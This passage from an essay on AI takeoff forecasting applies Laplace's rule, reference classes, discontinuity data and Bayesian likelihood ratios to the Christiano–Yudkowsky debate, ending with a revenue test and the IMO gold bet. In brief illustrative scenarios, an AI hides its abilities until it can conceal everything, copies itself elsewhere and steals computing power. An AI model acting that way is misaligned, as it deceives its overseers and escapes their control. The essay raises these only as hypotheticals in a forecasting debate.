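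To apply the rule to takeoff, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. If each takeoff is a trial, there have been none, and the rule gives one half, as indifference did. If each year is a trial, the rule estimates when takeoff will happen, not whether it will be fast.

Even for questions about timing, the probability from Laplace's rule can depend on the length of a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a formula that avoids this problem. If something has not happened in *n* years, its probability of happening in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*). As far as anyone knows, world output has never doubled within a single year, and 74 years remain until 2100. The probability of such a doubling by 2100 is 0.7 per cent if the count starts in the early days of farming, about 10,000 years ago; 21 per cent if it starts in 1750, around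 the start of the Industrial Revolution; and 51 per cent if it starts in 1956, when AI research began.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50 per cent chance in the first trial. One reader adds that the rule also treats the chance as constant, whereas improving technology presumably makes AGI more likely over time. The rule's estimate, *m*/(*n* + *m*), also approaches 1 as the number of future trials, *m*, grows, so the rule implies that anything that has not happened yet will happen eventually. This makes it useless for questions with no deadline, such as Christiano's original question.

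Keynes objected that the rule contradicts itself because it begins by treating the chance of an event as unknown and ends by giving the event a probability of one half, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains. This seems less damaging than he thought. Someone who has no idea how a coin is weighted can give heads a probability of one half, just as she would for a fair coin. Her credence is less resilient than it would be for the fair coin, since under the rule a single toss that lands heads moves it to 67 per cent.

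The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later generalised the rule by adding a setting, λ, for how slowly a person learns from experience. Suppose there are three kinds of outcome and one of them has failed to occur in ten trials. Its probability in the next trial is 8 per cent if λ is 3 and 25 per cent if λ is 30. Logic doesn't determine the value of λ, although Carnap hoped to derive probabilities from logic.

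### How often technologies jump

Counting real cases at least brings in some facts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured them in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year was at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

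The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if one of them judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. Of the 38 trends they examined, 12 (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37, with the same ten events. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. By contrast, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

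AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs, so the 32 per cent is not the frequency of jumps in technology generally. The group regards its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, although it followed some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

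The percentage also covers jumps at any time in a trend's recorded history, while a takeoff forecaster needs the probability of a jump around the time AI reaches human level. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1 per cent chance of one per decade.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each and judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, had probably had a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gave him a probability of roughly 10 per cent that a technology would have a large, robust jump at some point in its life. He raised this to 30 per cent for AI, at perhaps 2 per cent a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps, but said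 the adjustment wasn't principled. An AI Impacts researcher replied that some of the 50 entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies and so have more chances to include a jump.

Sempere's 30 per cent matches Christiano's only by coincidence. A large jump in AI's abilities could come at any time and leave the economy almost unchanged.

The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts found 11 jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Forecasters face the same choice of curve with world output, which has also grown faster and faster over most of history.

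Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the height of a building. Of 16 such trends, 11 had a large jump. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring what people wanted from a product had one. Six is a small sample, but world output is a far broader measure than any of these, which is some reason to expect it to jump less often than the height of the tallest building.

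The study also leaves out cases where a measure goes from zero to something, as the number of scooters of a new brand does on the first day of production. AI Impacts notes this exclusion in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, where it calls the base rate of large jumps extremely low. Someone who expects AGI to be more like the first aeroplane than like a faster aeroplane might therefore dismiss the whole study. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This is a good answer if people can use the ability at once, but the first aeroplanes took years to become useful.

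A low rate of jumps is only weak evidence against fast takeoff, because smooth progress can be fast too. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster accepts Davidson's 6 per cent probability of a jump around the human level, and that such a jump guarantees a fast takeoff. To reach 30 per cent overall, she needs to give fast takeoff a probability of about 26 per cent if there is no jump. Smooth but very steep progress then accounts for 24 of her 30 percentage points, and the study of jumps provides almost no evidence about how likely such progress is.

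### Earlier accelerations of the world economy

Christiano's test is about world output, so the history of world output is more directly relevant. He chose a ratio of four between the two doubling times so that the change would be more abrupt than any in the historical record. AI Impacts checked this in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) by looking for times when output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years.

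The group found two cases in which output doubled without having previously doubled over a period four times as long. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled within 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. The second case is less certain because the estimates are sparse, but it coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this test.

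In 2021, a commenter told Christiano about the two cases, and he conceded that his claim about historical precedent had been wrong. He rewrote it to say that a fast takeoff would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. At that speed, the 6,000-year doubling would take about seven months. He was sceptical of the numbers and suspected that future revisions would steadily soften these early accelerations, but he still thought a ratio of four would not look very strange.

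He had good reason to doubt the data, since nobody kept accounts in 4000 BC. The series combines many researchers' population estimates with an assumption that output per person stayed roughly constant early on, so a "doubling of world output" in this period is largely a doubling in estimated population. The dates of the estimates can be a thousand years or more apart, which could hide a slower doubling followed by a quicker one. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 warning that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

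A forecaster can't justify a very low probability of fast takeoff by arguing that world output has never accelerated so abruptly, because the best available figures suggest that it has. But she can't infer from them how an economy with computers and stock markets would behave.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the group of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. Fast takeoff belongs to many such groups, including jumps in technology, changes in how economies grow, predictions of upheaval, and developments computer scientists have expected. Each group has its own frequency, and the facts of the case don't indicate which one to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this reference class problem, often treated as a difficulty only for people who define probability as frequency, also affects other accounts, including those on which probabilities are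 degrees of belief. He concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. The probability of fast takeoff given that AI is a new technology can differ, without contradiction, from its probability given that AI changes how the economy grows.

An insurer can avoid much of the reference class problem because it has data on thousands of drivers. It can try grouping them by age, postcode and type of car, and keep whichever classes best predict the next year's accidents. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual one. By that argument, they can't solve it for takeoff, which is an individual case.

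Suppose a forecaster considers two classes. From technology trends she takes 3 per cent, a little above what AI Impacts' rate of jumps implies for two decades. For changes in the mode of economic growth, she counts the arrival of farming as fast and that of industry as slow. One out of two is 50 per cent, and Laplace's rule agrees, since (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) is also one half. If *w* is the weight she gives to the growth class, an overall probability of 30 per cent requires:

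0.5 × *w* + 0.03 × (1 − *w*) = 0.3

This makes *w* about 57 per cent. With a different weight, she could have defended any other result from 3 to 50 per cent. If she picked 57 because 30 sounded reasonable, the result is still her original hunch, presented as a calculation.

The 30 per cent is more than a compromise if the weight expresses a belief about the world that evidence could change. If she can't name anything that would change the weight, the 30 per cent is only a compromise. She might think there is a 57 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy as farming did, by changing what limits economic growth, and a 43 per cent chance that it will spread like an ordinary technology. If she then sees something three times as probable on the farming view as on the other, her weight on the farming view rises from 57 to 80 per cent and her probability of fast takeoff from 30 to about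 41.

The figures in the average have their own weaknesses. The 3 per cent is probably too low, because it is a rate of jumps and takeoff can be fast without a jump. The 50 per cent comes from two cases, one of which depends on population estimates for prehistory.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to keep what is useful in Laplace's rule while replacing its worst assumption. He asked what someone should believe about the date of AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet succeeded.

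Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project. After 64 years of failure, it still gives a 20 per cent chance of success in the next 16 years, up to 2036. If each trial is a month of research instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 per cent.

Davidson lets the forecaster choose when the trials start, what counts as a trial, the probability of success in the first trial, and how quickly failures reduce it. In the simplest version, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* becomes 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI in a given year falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364 after 64 failed years, so a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 4 per cent instead of 20.

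He chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the first-trial probability by comparing several reference classes. One was technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, for which he listed 11 examples that took a median of 75 years. When he also counted researchers' time and computing power as trials, and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, his central estimate for 2036 was 8 per cent, with plausible values from 1 to 18 per cent.

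Davidson applied this method to the date of AGI and not to the speed of takeoff, but it can be adapted. Let each change in the mode of economic growth be a trial, and let 1/*N* be the probability of a fast one before looking at history. After *n* changes, *s* of them fast, the probability that the next is fast is (1 + *s*)/(*N* + *n*). The table shows the results for three illustrative starting points and three ways of reading the record:

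| Starting probability | Farming and industry both slow | Farming fast, industry slow | Two fast changes in farming, industry slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 17% | 23% |
| 25% | 17% | 33% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 60% |

With only two or three cases, the starting probability affects the estimate about as much as all the evidence from economic history does. The range in the table includes 30 per cent, but also 10 and 60. The method is mainly useful for showing two people who disagree whether they differ over the starting probability or over the historical evidence, such as what happened in 4000 BC.

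Davidson admits that his inputs are highly subjective and that his arguments from reference classes are all fairly weak. He also notes that the method assumes a constant chance of success in each trial and ignores evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. In late 2026, AI systems are settling famous problems in mathematics, so the omission more probably makes the probabilities too low. The 8 per cent figure for 2036 was a starting point, set before looking at the technology, and is not a suitable forecast now.

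### Karnofsky and the burden of proof

Many people say that wild claims about imminent upheaval need very strong evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to quantify this reaction. If someone says her start-up will be the next Google, listeners doubt it because almost none of the huge number of start-ups become the next Google. He suggests that when a claim feels too wild, there is usually some simple way of looking at things that makes it improbable. That gives a prior, which determines how much evidence the claim needs.

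He tests this on his own view that there is a 15–30 per cent chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so a randomly chosen century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. But he thinks it reasonable to give a 10 per cent chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries. That is 1 in 1,000 for each of those centuries, or 10,000 times the 1 in 10 million figure.

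Karnofsky uses the comparison to show that the burden of proof is lighter than it first seems, but it also shows that whoever frames the question largely sets that burden. He offers several other starting points, including Davidson's figures and the record of past AI forecasts, but no rule for combining them, and a less sympathetic writer could choose different ones. As he points out, three of the four main arguments he summarises rest on reports from Open Philanthropy, which he was helping to run at the time. He asks whether and when AI will transform the world, so his answer doesn't settle how fast it would do so.

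Starting probabilities are still useful against vague objections. One natural objection is that the economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries and doesn't change that fast. Karnofsky says this makes him sceptical of transformative AI before 2036 in particular. But Laplace's rule, applied to the steady growth since 1750, still gives a 21 per cent probability that the economy will double within a single year by 2100. Starting from a first-year probability of 1 in 1,000, instead of Laplace's one half, lowers this to about 5 per cent. Both figures justify doubting that such a doubling will happen, but not treating the idea as absurd.

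Ordinary evidence can outweigh even a tiny prior. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning, and a newspaper prints its number as the winner. If the newspaper gets one draw in a thousand wrong, and is equally likely to print any wrong number when it does, the holder should be 99.9 per cent sure that she has won. The newspaper would almost never print her number by mistake, so its report has a likelihood ratio of about 10 billion. No argument about takeoff is nearly as strong, but a low prior alone can't show that an argument is too weak to overcome it.

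### Rare events that are likely in a particular case

World output has accelerated abruptly twice in about 12,000 years, according to AI Impacts' figures. A century picked at random therefore has a less than 2 per cent chance of containing the start of such an acceleration. This does not mean that a fast takeoff has a probability of 2 per cent.

Suppose one flight in 10,000 lands at an airport other than its destination, but nine in ten flights with a failed engine do. A passenger who has just heard that an engine has failed should expect to land somewhere else. The one-in-10,000 figure is still correct for all flights, but she knows that hers belongs to a much smaller group.

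Growth of 100 per cent a year would be unlike anything in recorded history, so someone who expects world output to double within a single year at some point has already accepted that a rare event will happen. The remaining question is whether a four-year doubling is completed first, and rates per century don't help answer it. The few earlier changes in how the economy grew are a better comparison, and half of them may have been abrupt. Christiano's 30 per cent also allowed for futures in which no such growth occurs, but he gave those only a minority of his probability.

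The choice of prior determines how much evidence a forecaster needs to reach 30 per cent, and in which direction. A forecaster who starts from the 3 per cent prior based on technology trends needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14 in favour of fast takeoff. One who starts from the 50 per cent prior based on growth history needs a ratio of about 2.3 against it. Christiano found none of the main arguments for fast takeoff convincing, so he is unlikely to have started at 3 per cent and reached 30. His figure makes more sense if he started with a fairly high probability and lowered it because of his own arguments for gradual progress.

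## Turning arguments about takeoff into evidence

A forecaster who starts at 50 per cent and ends at 30 has multiplied her odds of fast takeoff by 3/7, or about 0.43. An argument has no likelihood ratio of its own, but it usually cites facts that can have one. For each argument, she can estimate how probable those facts would be if takeoff is going to be fast and if it is going to be slow, and then apply Bayes' rule.

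It is hard to judge how surprising the facts are, because most of them are already known. A forecaster who knows that humans far outstripped chimpanzees, for example, has to imagine not knowing it.

The worked examples below use illustrative probabilities and, to keep the arithmetic short, leave out futures with neither kind of takeoff. Someone who includes those futures should compare fast takeoff with all the alternatives combined.

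### A cruder version usually comes first

Christiano's main argument for slow takeoff is that a cruder version of a technology usually comes first and already has a large effect. This argument rests on historical facts. According to Astral Codex Ten, his preferred examples include chess programs, computers and ships, which all improved along fairly smooth curves.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is always some precursor, but denies that it must have much effect. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he points out that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added only a little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. No earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in behaviour. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has a reason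 to wait to act until it can hide everything.

Christiano answers that jumps happen mostly in small fields, where one team can leap ahead of the rest. When a lot of money is at stake, people invest in a new approach while it is still worse than the old one, so everyone sees it coming. He thinks too few people were working on Go for progress to be smooth. AI is now a very crowded field, which supports his view. But a critic can object that after any surprise, someone can define the field narrowly enough to make it look uncrowded.

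The history of ships is relevant to AI only if both reflect something general about how technology develops, and AI may be an exception. Suppose the forecaster thinks there was a 90 per cent chance of a record this smooth if takeoff will be slow, and a 25 per cent chance if it will be fast. The likelihood ratio for fast versus slow takeoff is then 25 divided by 90, or about 0.28.

### Humans and chimpanzees

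Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. The second step took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though the blog calls this a very forced comparison.

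Christiano's explanation is that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't aiming at useful technology. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups share inventions. Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters what evolution was selecting for. He argues that a small change to brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced minds that can design nuclear plants, so small changes can have very wide effects, and AI researchers might find one too.

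The chimps bear on takeoff through a further claim, that general intelligence has a threshold beyond which a small improvement brings many abilities at once. Suppose the forecaster gives a threshold a 60 per cent chance if takeoff is going to be fast and 30 per cent if it is going to be slow. With a threshold, she thinks evolution had a 90 per cent chance of producing a jump like the one from chimps to humans. Without one, she gives it 50 per cent, because she finds Christiano's explanation fairly plausible. The probability of the jump is then:

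- if takeoff is fast, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
- if takeoff is slow, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

The ratio is only 1.19. If she thought Christiano's explanation far-fetched and cut the 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the ratio would rise to 1.7. It could never exceed 2, because she thinks a threshold is only twice as probable given fast takeoff as it is given slow takeoff.

Christiano made a similar point in his 2018 essay, writing that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much we can learn about intelligence from chimps. If evolution had at least a 50 per cent chance of producing such a jump without a threshold, the jump can at most double the odds that there is a threshold. If the chance was only 5 per cent, the jump can multiply those odds by up to 20. Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few inconvenient facts often don't deserve a high prior. Much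 of their disagreement about chimps is therefore about how plausible Christiano's explanation would have seemed before anyone knew the result. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises that explanation, but its author became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff as a result.

### AI that improves AI

Like Yudkowsky, Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research, but he argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, so growth will accelerate without a sudden jump. Yudkowsky replies that the gap between the two might be a month. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving minds to building simple AI systems, which is a very short time on an evolutionary scale.

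AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast or far enough to dominate everything else. It would find the argument strong if numerical models of the loop showed very fast growth. Forecasters have since built several models of the loop.

Both sides expect AI to improve AI, so the fact that it can do so is only weak evidence for either. It would be stronger evidence of an abrupt takeoff if AI's usefulness to researchers stalled. Astral Codex Ten argues that an abrupt takeoff requires AI to help researchers a little, then stop becoming more useful to them for a long stretch of technical progress, and then become superintelligent. It casts doubt on this sequence by comparing AI to interns, who do much of the work in many laboratories but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. AI could similarly do two-thirds of the research before it can do all of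 it.

A fast takeoff almost requires a strong feedback loop, but a slow one could happen with a weak loop. If the forecaster gives the facts cited here a 90 per cent chance under fast takeoff and 75 per cent under slow, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 in favour of fast takeoff.

### One missing insight

AI may lack some key idea, and whoever finds it could go from useful tools to general intelligence in one step. Yudkowsky's examples include the Wright brothers, who concentrated on stability and built a wind tunnel, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and performed far better than specialists expected. Christiano thinks such cases are uncommon and that past AI applications owed relatively little to key insights. AI Impacts notes that large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things before. If researchers already have the key idea, the remaining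 work is mostly adding hardware, which would normally bring gradual progress.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that many ideas are still missing, citing AI's poor performance on truly novel tasks and the huge amount of data it needs to learn. The other debater, Abram, replies that AI companies have changed their training methods substantially twice in a few years, and that researchers who fail to fix a weakness can try again. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which would be surprising if they lacked some essential ingredient of original thought. This weakens Tsvi's first piece of evidence.

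If AGI depends on an insight nobody has found yet, early AGI is less probable, but a fast takeoff is more probable once somebody finds it. It seems defensible for a reader of the 2018 essay to assign the historical facts a probability of 55 per cent under fast takeoff and 50 per cent under slow takeoff, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

### From 50 per cent to 30

The forecaster now multiplies her odds by each ratio in turn:

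| Facts | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 50% |
| Most technologies improved gradually | 25% | 90% | 0.28 | 22% |
| Humans far outstripped chimps | 74% | 62% | 1.19 | 25% |
| AI can help to improve AI | 90% | 75% | 1.20 | 28% |
| Some breakthroughs needed one insight | 55% | 50% | 1.10 | 30% |

These inputs come from working backwards from 30 per cent, so the table doesn't support Christiano's figure. It describes one set of opinions that would lead to it. Other opinions that are just as easy to defend lead elsewhere:

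| Change to the illustrative inputs | Final credence |
|---|---|
| Start at 20% | 10% |
| Gradual technologies: ratio of 0.5 | 44% |
| Chimps: ratio of 4 | 59% |
| Missing insight: ratio of 0.7 | 22% |
| Every ratio 1.5 times higher | 69% |
| Every ratio 1.5 times lower | 8% |

It is easy to be wrong by a factor of 1.5, for example by putting the chance of some fact under one hypothesis at 90 per cent instead of 60. Nobody can judge such chances much more precisely than that. If her four errors are independent, some will probably cancel out, so the typical combined error is a factor of about 2.25, which gives a range of 16 to 50 per cent for the result.

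So we can't use the calculation to distinguish 30 per cent from 20 or 40. It is more useful for locating the source of a disagreement. Two people who fill in the table separately may find they agree about chimps and self-improvement, and differ only over what the history of technology shows.

### Overlapping arguments, chosen examples and vivid stories

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each argument adds new evidence. When Christiano asked for historical examples of a decisive insight, Yudkowsky listed humans and chimps twice, so the arguments from evolution and from a missing insight partly rest on the same fact. Some fear that AI self-improvement will fizzle out below a certain level and run away above it. Christiano regards this as basically the threshold argument again. AI Impacts similarly treats two arguments about how cheaply people could run many copies of an AI as variants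 of one, and thinks neither works without a large jump from some other source.

Suppose three arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of fast takeoff. If they are independent, together they raise a 30 per cent credence to 92 per cent. If they are three versions of one argument, they raise it to 56 per cent. For each new argument, the forecaster should ask how probable its facts are given everything she has already counted. Gradualists can double-count evidence too. The forecaster in the table took her 50 per cent from the history of economic growth, so she can't count smooth growth in world output again among the gradual technologies.

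The choice of examples causes a related problem. Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, and Christiano cites chess programs and ships. Bitcoin's sudden appearance would be decent evidence if someone had picked Bitcoin at random. But an advocate who can search the whole history of technology will find a few sudden successes whether takeoff is going to be fast or slow, so finding them has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A count of all the cases on a list compiled for another purpose is much better evidence.

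A detailed story isn't evidence either. Yudkowsky describes an AI that helps with experiments inside a company, improves its own design, realises that it should hide its abilities, copies itself elsewhere and steals computing power. He offers this as a counterexample to the idea that a smooth series of precursors guarantees smooth effects, and warns readers not to treat it as his prediction. It works as a counterexample, but each added detail makes the story less probable, even while making it easier to imagine. A story should raise her credence only if she had overlooked that kind of future. In that case she is correcting an earlier mistake, and she should look for overlooked slow takeoffs as well.

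Yudkowsky also complains that gradualists offer no concrete picture of how AI could double the economy over four years without anyone building something far more powerful in the meantime. That is a reasonable challenge, but gradual change is hard to describe concretely in advance, as few people in 1750 could have described the Industrial Revolution.

### Arguments already heard

A forecaster's credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, also applies to arguments. If her credence is 30 per cent and she is sure that reading Yudkowsky's reply will raise it to 45, she should move to 45 without reading it. If she sees a one-in-three chance that the reply will raise it to 40, she must expect it to fall to 25 otherwise, because a third of 40 plus two-thirds of 25 is 30.

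One reader of Christiano's 2018 essay followed this rule. He praised the essay but said it had moved him away from gradual takeoff, because he already knew Christiano's basic view and had expected a post with so much thought behind it to be more convincing. Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them half the time when they hear his arguments. Strictly, "half" is right only if the moves in each direction are equally large. Another reader, who hadn't known the reply about chimps, moved towards gradual takeoff. Both reactions can be reasonable, since the first reader had already allowed for arguments of this kind and the second had not.

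People often break the rule. In Tsvi's debate, Abram admits that talking to some people moves his median estimate of the time to superintelligence to decades, while talking to others moves it to single-digit years. If someone's credence in fast takeoff similarly goes to 20 per cent after she talks to gradualists and 60 per cent after she talks to their opponents, and her next conversation is equally likely to be with either, her credence should be 40 per cent now. The swings should also shrink as the arguments become familiar.

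After the exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano, a small survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky). According to Astral Codex Ten, the median moved from 5 to 7. That shift is reasonable if the debate surprised them, but anyone who could have predicted their own shift should have made it beforehand.

### Christiano's revenue test

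Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected steady growth in the near term, so they had trouble finding anything observable they disagreed about. Christiano later proposed a test based on how much money AI earns before growth becomes explosive.

On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before then. On the fast view they will earn less, but nobody had said how much less. Christiano suggested a range from $10 million, which ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, and treated each tenfold step in it as equally likely to contain the start of a fast takeoff.

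There are six such steps, and $1 billion is two steps up. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, a third of the possible fast takeoffs are ruled out. Under slow takeoff, revenue was certain to get that far, so the likelihood ratio is 2/3. The odds of fast takeoff fall from 3:7 to 2:7, and the credence falls from 30 per cent to about 22. At $100 billion, four of the six steps have passed, so the likelihood ratio from the start is 1/3, the odds are 1:7, and the credence is 12.5 per cent.

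This test could have counted for fast takeoff as well as against it. Before revenue reached $1 billion, someone who accepted these assumptions gave a 10 per cent chance (a third of 30) to a fast takeoff beginning first, which would have raised her credence to 100 per cent. She gave a 90 per cent chance to revenue reaching $1 billion first, which would lower her credence to about 22 per cent. The probability-weighted average is still 30 per cent, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

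One commenter objected that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he hadn't made. He thought today's language models weren't early forms of AGI, so his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about their revenue, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that weaker systems won't transform the world first, and that this is a prediction about their impact. Christiano seems right. A hypothesis that allows any revenue up to $10 trillion has to divide its probability among all those amounts, so it should become less probable relative to one that predicted the right amount in advance.

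The commenter had a better point about the lower end of the range. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and people had known for decades that software could do some of its work. Hardly anyone could have expected ordinary AI to stay below $1 billion for ever, so passing that mark was no surprise on either view. Here is what happens to a 30 per cent credence under different assumptions about where a fast takeoff could begin:

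| Possible revenue at the start of a fast takeoff | After $1 billion | After $100 billion | After $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 22% | 12.5% | 7% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| $10 billion to $10 trillion | 30% | 22% | 12.5% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Christiano was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, as in the second row. Someone who chooses the last row avoids any loss so far, but has to explain why AI can earn $1 trillion, but not $10 trillion, without a takeoff.

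Revenue has since passed $100 billion, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached that annual rate between them by July 2026. Yet forecasters have mostly not moved towards slow takeoff. The Metaculus forecast for slow takeoff fell from 69 per cent in 2022 to 57 per cent in early 2025, and Christiano raised his probability of fast takeoff from 30 per cent to 40–50 per cent. Someone who accepts the full drop to 12.5 per cent and still ends at 45 per cent needs other evidence that favours fast takeoff by a factor of nearly 6.

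The amount of AI revenue is evidence for slow takeoff, but the speed of its growth is evidence for fast takeoff. Christiano guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Comparing that with the more recent figure of $100 billion suggests that revenue grew a hundredfold in about three years, or 4.6 times a year, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. In his simple model of the economy, takeoff is slow if AI output triples every year and fast if it quadruples. If AI kept up its recent pace until it produced as much as people do, takeoff would be fast. This is far from certain, because new industries usually slow down as they grow, and $100 billion is still only about a thousandth of world output.

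Rapid growth also made powerful AI seem closer. Christiano thought the surge in revenue and investment was almost certain if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world, and about 25 per cent likely otherwise. He therefore raised his probability from 25 to 50 per cent that scaling up such systems would soon transform the world. The sooner that happens, the less time there is for a four-year doubling beforehand.

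The test also provides evidence mainly against the most abrupt takeoffs, such as the one that starts in a basement. It provides little evidence about near misses, in which AI is already a large industry when output doubles within a year. Christiano's own credences moved in the same way, from the most abrupt scenarios towards near misses.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one short-term question on which they disagreed, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 per cent probability that an AI built before the contest would be able to do this under the usual time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's probability was at least 16 per cent, and Christiano later treated it as exactly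 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

No money was involved. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, a likelihood ratio of 2, because he had thought the event twice as probable as Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 per cent probability of that outcome was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84 per cent. The deadline later caused some confusion because both men had once mentioned the end of 2025. Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet by whether the AI existed before the contest, in a comment on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet.

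*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold. It solved the first five problems but not the sixth. Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model got the same score on the same five problems. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. He had given a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither model did.

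Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal for an AI might move him from 30 to 50 per cent on hard takeoff, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He gave gold an 8 per cent chance overall, which implies a chance of about 13 per cent if takeoff was going to be hard and 6 per cent if it wasn't. To be coherent, he also had to plan to drop to about 28 per cent on hard takeoff if no AI won gold.

There are good reasons to move less than that. Christiano thought the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, or with whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because so few people had worked on machine theorem proving. He described his forecast as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. A commenter suggested that a win for Yudkowsky should count in his favour by a ratio of about 1.05, not 2, and Christiano agreed that 2 was unreasonable as a general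 recommendation.

He had expected a win to show that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the steady scaling of machine learning. But according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said its model used only general-purpose techniques and wasn't specific to the Olympiad. That fits steady scaling at least as well as it fits his view.

Much of the evidence was also available before the contest. AI had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five problems the models solved were of easy to medium difficulty. Earlier systems could sometimes solve problems at that level. The sixth was one of only three problems since 2000 with the top difficulty rating. Solving the first five showed better reliability, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Someone who had followed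 AI mathematics since 2022 should have made most of her update in small steps before the contest.

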